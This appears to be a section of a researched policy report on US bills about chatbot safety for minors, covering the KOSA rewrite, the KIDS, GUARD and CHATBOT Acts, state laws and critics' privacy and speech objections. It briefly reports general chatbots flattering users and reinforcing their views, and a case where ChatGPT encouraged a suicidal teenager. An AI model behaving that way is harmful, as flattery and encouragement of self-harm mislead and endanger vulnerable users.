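A better test of harm would follow similar teenagers over time, some who use companions and some who don't, or randomly assign people to use a chatbot or go without one. Mitch Prinstein's call at the hearing for long-term research still applied a year later. The GAO reports that some companies are running randomized trials of chatbots built for mental health support, but that experts want more high-quality studies. It also says the Food and Drug Administration has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. Trials of those specialized products would provide little evidence about Character.AI or ChatGPT, because general chatbots tend to flatter users and reinforce what they already think.

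Torney was more certain than this evidence allows. In the testimony, Torney calls it "false and dangerous" to claim that companions can reduce loneliness. Yet the footnote to that passage cites a Harvard Business School working paper titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*, and Torney doesn't explain what is wrong with it. A chatbot could make many users less lonely and still be dangerous to a few who are suicidal, so Torney didn't need to deny the benefit to make the case for safeguards.

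The possible benefits are central to the argument against broad restrictions. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns against "moral panic". It favors parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, and opposes cutting children off from useful tools. By that standard, Common Sense Media's tests strongly support requiring chatbots to respond properly to a suicidal child. They give weaker support to Torney's larger demand, to limit access to companions for everyone under 18, because the group did not test how many teenagers benefit from them.

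## The bills since late 2025: duty of care, age verification and chatbot bans

Since late 2025, members of Congress have proposed safeguards inside chatbots and bans on minors' access to them. They have also resumed their dispute over KOSA.

### The House rewrites KOSA

In the fall of 2025, parents who had campaigned for KOSA heard from congressional staff and advocacy groups that it might return to the House without its duty of care. Feiner reported this as a rumor in *A contentious kids safety bill might be getting gutted* (November 2025), and neither the House sponsors nor the committee's leaders would address it directly. The draft released just before Thanksgiving did omit the duty of care, and only required platforms to have policies for a short list of harms, such as threats of violence and sexual abuse.

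It was one of 19 bills that a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee discussed at a three-hour hearing in early December. Feiner's *A leading kids safety bill has been poison pilled, supporters say* (December 2025) summarizes all of them. Only two were about chatbots. The SAFE Bots Act would have made chatbots state that they are not human and offer suicide prevention resources to users who mention suicidal thoughts. The AWARE Act would have required the FTC to write educational materials.

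Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the full committee, said courts might block the old KOSA under the First Amendment, as they had blocked similar state laws. "A law that gets struck down protects no one," he said. That is a reasonable defense of dropping the duty of care, but it doesn't explain the draft's other big change, which barred states from enacting or enforcing any law that relates to the same provisions. Some of those state laws might have survived in court, so children in some states could have had less protection than before.

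KOSA's supporters objected most to this preemption clause. Haley McNamara of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called passing the bill "worse than inaction" and said it put every state law protecting children online in jeopardy. That is probably an overstatement, but companies could have used the clause's broad wording, "relates to," against many state laws. Deb Schmill, whose daughter Becca died of fentanyl poisoning after getting drugs through social media, told Feiner she did not believe Guthrie's explanation. She blamed House leaders for putting him in a difficult position.

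Feiner writes that the compromise "seems to satisfy no one". That is mostly fair, although opponents of the duty of care had won their main point. Sarah Philips of Fight for the Future told her in November that the group could probably support much of what remained, such as protective default settings and limits on infinite scrolling. In 2024 Feiner's comments mostly treated the critics' fears as reasonable, but in December 2025 she wrote of the "gutting" of the duty of care, which is how the provision's supporters saw the change.

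### Age checks by app stores

Much of the hearing was about app stores. The App Store Accountability Act, a federal version of laws in states such as Utah and Texas, would require app stores to verify users' ages by something stronger than a birth date and pass an age range on to apps. Another draft, the Parents Over Platforms Act, would let users enter their own age. Feiner points out that these proposals appear to contradict each other. John James, the Michigan Republican sponsoring the first, told her he wanted both.

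With app store checks, users would not have to give sensitive information to hundreds of separate apps. A chatbot company that received a user's age range could also no longer plausibly claim that it took a 13-year-old for an adult. But teenagers can open many chatbots in a web browser instead. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat who had co-sponsored the earlier House KOSA, told Feiner that age verification technology was not "as well-vetted" as a duty of care.

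### The KIDS Act

In March 2026 the committee's Republicans combined 12 measures into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act and approved it on a party-line vote. Democrats objected mainly to its preemption of state laws. In June, Guthrie reached a deal with the committee's senior Democrat, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, that added privacy protections for minors and a registry of data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026). The deal also let states keep or pass stricter laws. Pallone called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could even adopt their own duty of care.

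The House passed the kids bill 267–117 on June 29, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, and the bill cleared that by 11 votes. It would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and parental controls for games, messaging and chatbots.

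The deal addressed the parents' strongest objection from December, but it did not win over KOSA's Senate sponsors. Richard Blumenthal had already called the revised bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, said the bill would shield social media companies from the lawsuits they increasingly face. The new preemption language weakens that argument, though a company could still cite its compliance with the federal standard as evidence that it acted reasonably.

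### The GUARD Act

Josh Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the parents testified. The original text, in AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025* (2025), covers two overlapping kinds of product:

- An AI chatbot takes open-ended input and gives replies that its developer has not fully scripted. Programs that can discuss only a narrow subject are exempt.
- An AI companion is a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate the simulation of interpersonal or emotional interaction", friendship or therapy.

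Under this version, everyone in the United States, including adults, would need an account and an age check to use any AI chatbot. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until users verified their age with a government ID or another reliable method, and would have to recheck ages periodically. They could keep the age data only as long as necessary and could not share or sell it.

The bill would bar minors only from AI companions. *Senators propose banning teens from using AI chatbots* (October 2025), by Feiner's colleague Emma Roth, wrongly describes it as a ban on all AI chatbots for people under 18. The practical result could still have been close to what Roth described. EFF argued that the definition of a companion would easily cover ChatGPT, which can sound friendly and sympathetic even though most people don't use it for companionship.

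All chatbots would have to identify themselves as non-human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes, and could not claim to be licensed professionals. The bill would also create two crimes, each with a fine of up to $100,000. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it poses a risk of drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. This is very broad, because almost any general chatbot poses some risk of producing sexual content. The second crime covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or imminent violence.

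The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation of the age and disclosure rules. EFF wrote that state attorneys general could enforce these fines too, but the original text let them seek only court orders.

The Senate Judiciary Committee amended the bill and approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, after what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry", according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The most important change focused the age checks and restrictions on AI companions, as EFF acknowledged. The maximum penalty rose to $250,000, and state laws at least as protective would remain in force, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version the same day.

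### The CHATBOT Act and other proposals

Two days before that vote, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill built around parental control. Its sponsors also include the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and the Republican John Curtis. The original text, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), would require a parent-managed family account for children under 13. Teenagers would need a parent's verifiable consent, which the parent could revoke.

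A family account would let parents limit a child's time with the chatbot, turn off notifications and rewards, decide how long the chatbot remembers what the child tells it, and read every conversation. All these settings would start at the most protective option. If a teenager's parents consented but did not set up a family account, the time limit and most other settings would stay at that option. The text doesn't define the most protective time limit, which, read literally, would be zero minutes.

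The bill has two large gaps. It does not require age verification, so its rules apply only if a company knows, or should know from the circumstances, that a user is a minor. It also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot. Nhando (2026) warns in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* that this could exclude chatbots built into larger platforms. One such chatbot is Meta AI, which did very badly in Common Sense Media's tests.

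Curtis and Schiff introduced another bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, on June 23, 2026. Curtis said parents needed to be confident that AI tools were not exposing children to harmful content or fostering "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

States have been at least as active. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Feiner reported in a short June 2026 post that New York lawmakers had passed a bill to restrict companies from letting teenagers use chatbots that suggest they are human. It still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature.

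### What would happen to a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a general chatbot for help with chemistry homework, then a companion app to talk to a fictional boyfriend. The table is based on the assumption that the general chatbot does not count as an AI companion.

| Bill | General chatbot | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Age check, then access with regular reminders that it is not human | Age check, then no access, even with a parent's permission |
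| GUARD Act, as amended | Access with reminders, without the age check required for companions | Age check, then no access |
| CHATBOT Act | Access with a parent's consent, if the company knows the user's age | The same |
| KIDS Act | Access, with controls for parents | The same |
| New York bill | Access, if the chatbot does not suggest it is human | No access if it does |

The CHATBOT Act's protections may never apply to a 15-year-old who claims to be 20. The GUARD Act is much stronger here because it does not accept a stated birth date as proof of age, although a determined teenager might still get around the check.

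The amended GUARD Act would have kept 16-year-old Adam Raine away from ChatGPT only if ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot. OpenAI could face a fine under the bill if it knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that encouraged suicide, but the fine would come afterwards and would not oblige the company to intervene.

Nhando made a similar criticism of both Senate bills in May. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm without alerting his parents, and Nhando wrote that neither bill would require a company to act on even one such message. Senators partly fixed this that August by amending the CHATBOT Act to make companies refer suicidal minors to crisis resources and, if the minor has a family account, notify the parents. This provision responds more directly than any other in these bills to the failures in the chat logs, but it still depends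 on the company knowing the user's age.

### Privacy, speech and parents' choices

EFF objects to age verification because it affects adults too. Collections of identity documents attract hackers, and a verified account can tie a person's conversations to a real name. The GUARD Act's limits on keeping and sharing age data are its sponsors' best answer, but EFF replies that periodic rechecks force companies to keep the data or collect it again. The April amendment reduced the number of adults affected but kept the checks for AI companions, where they are most sensitive because people tell companions things they might never say under their own names.

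The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ambrose's report, thinks courts would probably strike down the GUARD Act for restricting too much lawful speech. Its article *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* also says the bill would keep children off chatbots "entirely", which contradicts the article's own description of the companion ban. ITIF's legal argument is stronger. The bill declares that protecting children from these chatbots is a "compelling" government interest, but a court would also ask whether a complete ban goes further than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas age verification law in 2025, but that law was about pornography, and most of what an AI companion writes is not pornographic. Guthrie's warning about laws that get struck down therefore also applies to the GUARD Act.

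EFF also expects companies to block more than the law requires. "Companies won't parse small distinctions," it wrote just before the April vote, as quoted in The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*. Critics made the same argument about KOSA. The amendment weakens that argument but doesn't eliminate it, because a company may still be unsure whether a friendly general chatbot counts as a companion. Hawley replies that the bill still lets companies offer minors age-appropriate chatbots for learning and leisure. He called the bill "very modest" and said he had sometimes wanted to go further.

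The critics disagree about parental controls. ITIF complains that the GUARD Act gives parents no way to consent and treats a 13-year-old like a 16-year-old. It wants better parental controls, which the CHATBOT Act would provide, but EFF opposes that bill too. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate". The requirement that parents be able to read full conversations is the hardest part to defend for older teenagers, some of whom will ask a chatbot about things they are afraid to discuss at home. But the requirement to notify parents before a teenager signs up has real value. Megan Garcia thought her son was using something like a video game, and parental controls do little for parents who don't know that the app exists.

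The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* overstates the bill by calling age verification a precondition for access. The bill's original text states that nothing in it requires age verification. Companies might still check ages to avoid liability, as critics have long predicted they would under KOSA.

### The Senate's votes and what followed

On August 5, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved four bills by voice vote, including the CHATBOT Act and KOSA, which contains a duty of care, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the votes as unanimous, but a voice vote does not record how each senator voted. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the committee, said that day that he still feared officials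 could use KOSA against LGBTQ young people (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*, 2026).

Another bill, Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit chatbots' memory of what minors tell them. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer memory, for example for language learning. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was risky for children (Liu, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, 2026). The bill lost its private right of action, which would have let families sue under it, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

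KOSA had 75 cosponsors by then, more than the 60 votes needed for cloture. The House is the obstacle, as it was in 2024. The two chambers planned to negotiate in the fall, but as of early December 2026 there was no sign of an agreement, or of a Senate floor vote on KOSA, the GUARD Act or the CHATBOT Act. The bills have little time left because this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### State laws and AI preemption

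Feiner reported in December 2025 that lawmakers might combine the child safety bills with a measure overriding state AI laws, though this already looked less likely. In June 2026 she noted a 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that could override state AI laws for three years. By September, Senate negotiators were working on their own version. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that this version would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws.

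Ambrose makes the main argument for a national standard, which is that dozens of different state laws would be hard for companies to follow and might still not protect children well. State laws are also not always tougher on the industry. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies, including Google, have been trying to shape state chatbot rules so that some of their main products are exempt.

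A general AI law could also undo the compromise that got the KIDS Act through the House. Pallone accepted that bill because states could still pass stronger rules. If Congress later overrides state AI laws without an exception for child safety, it could void state chatbot laws that the KIDS Act would have left in place.
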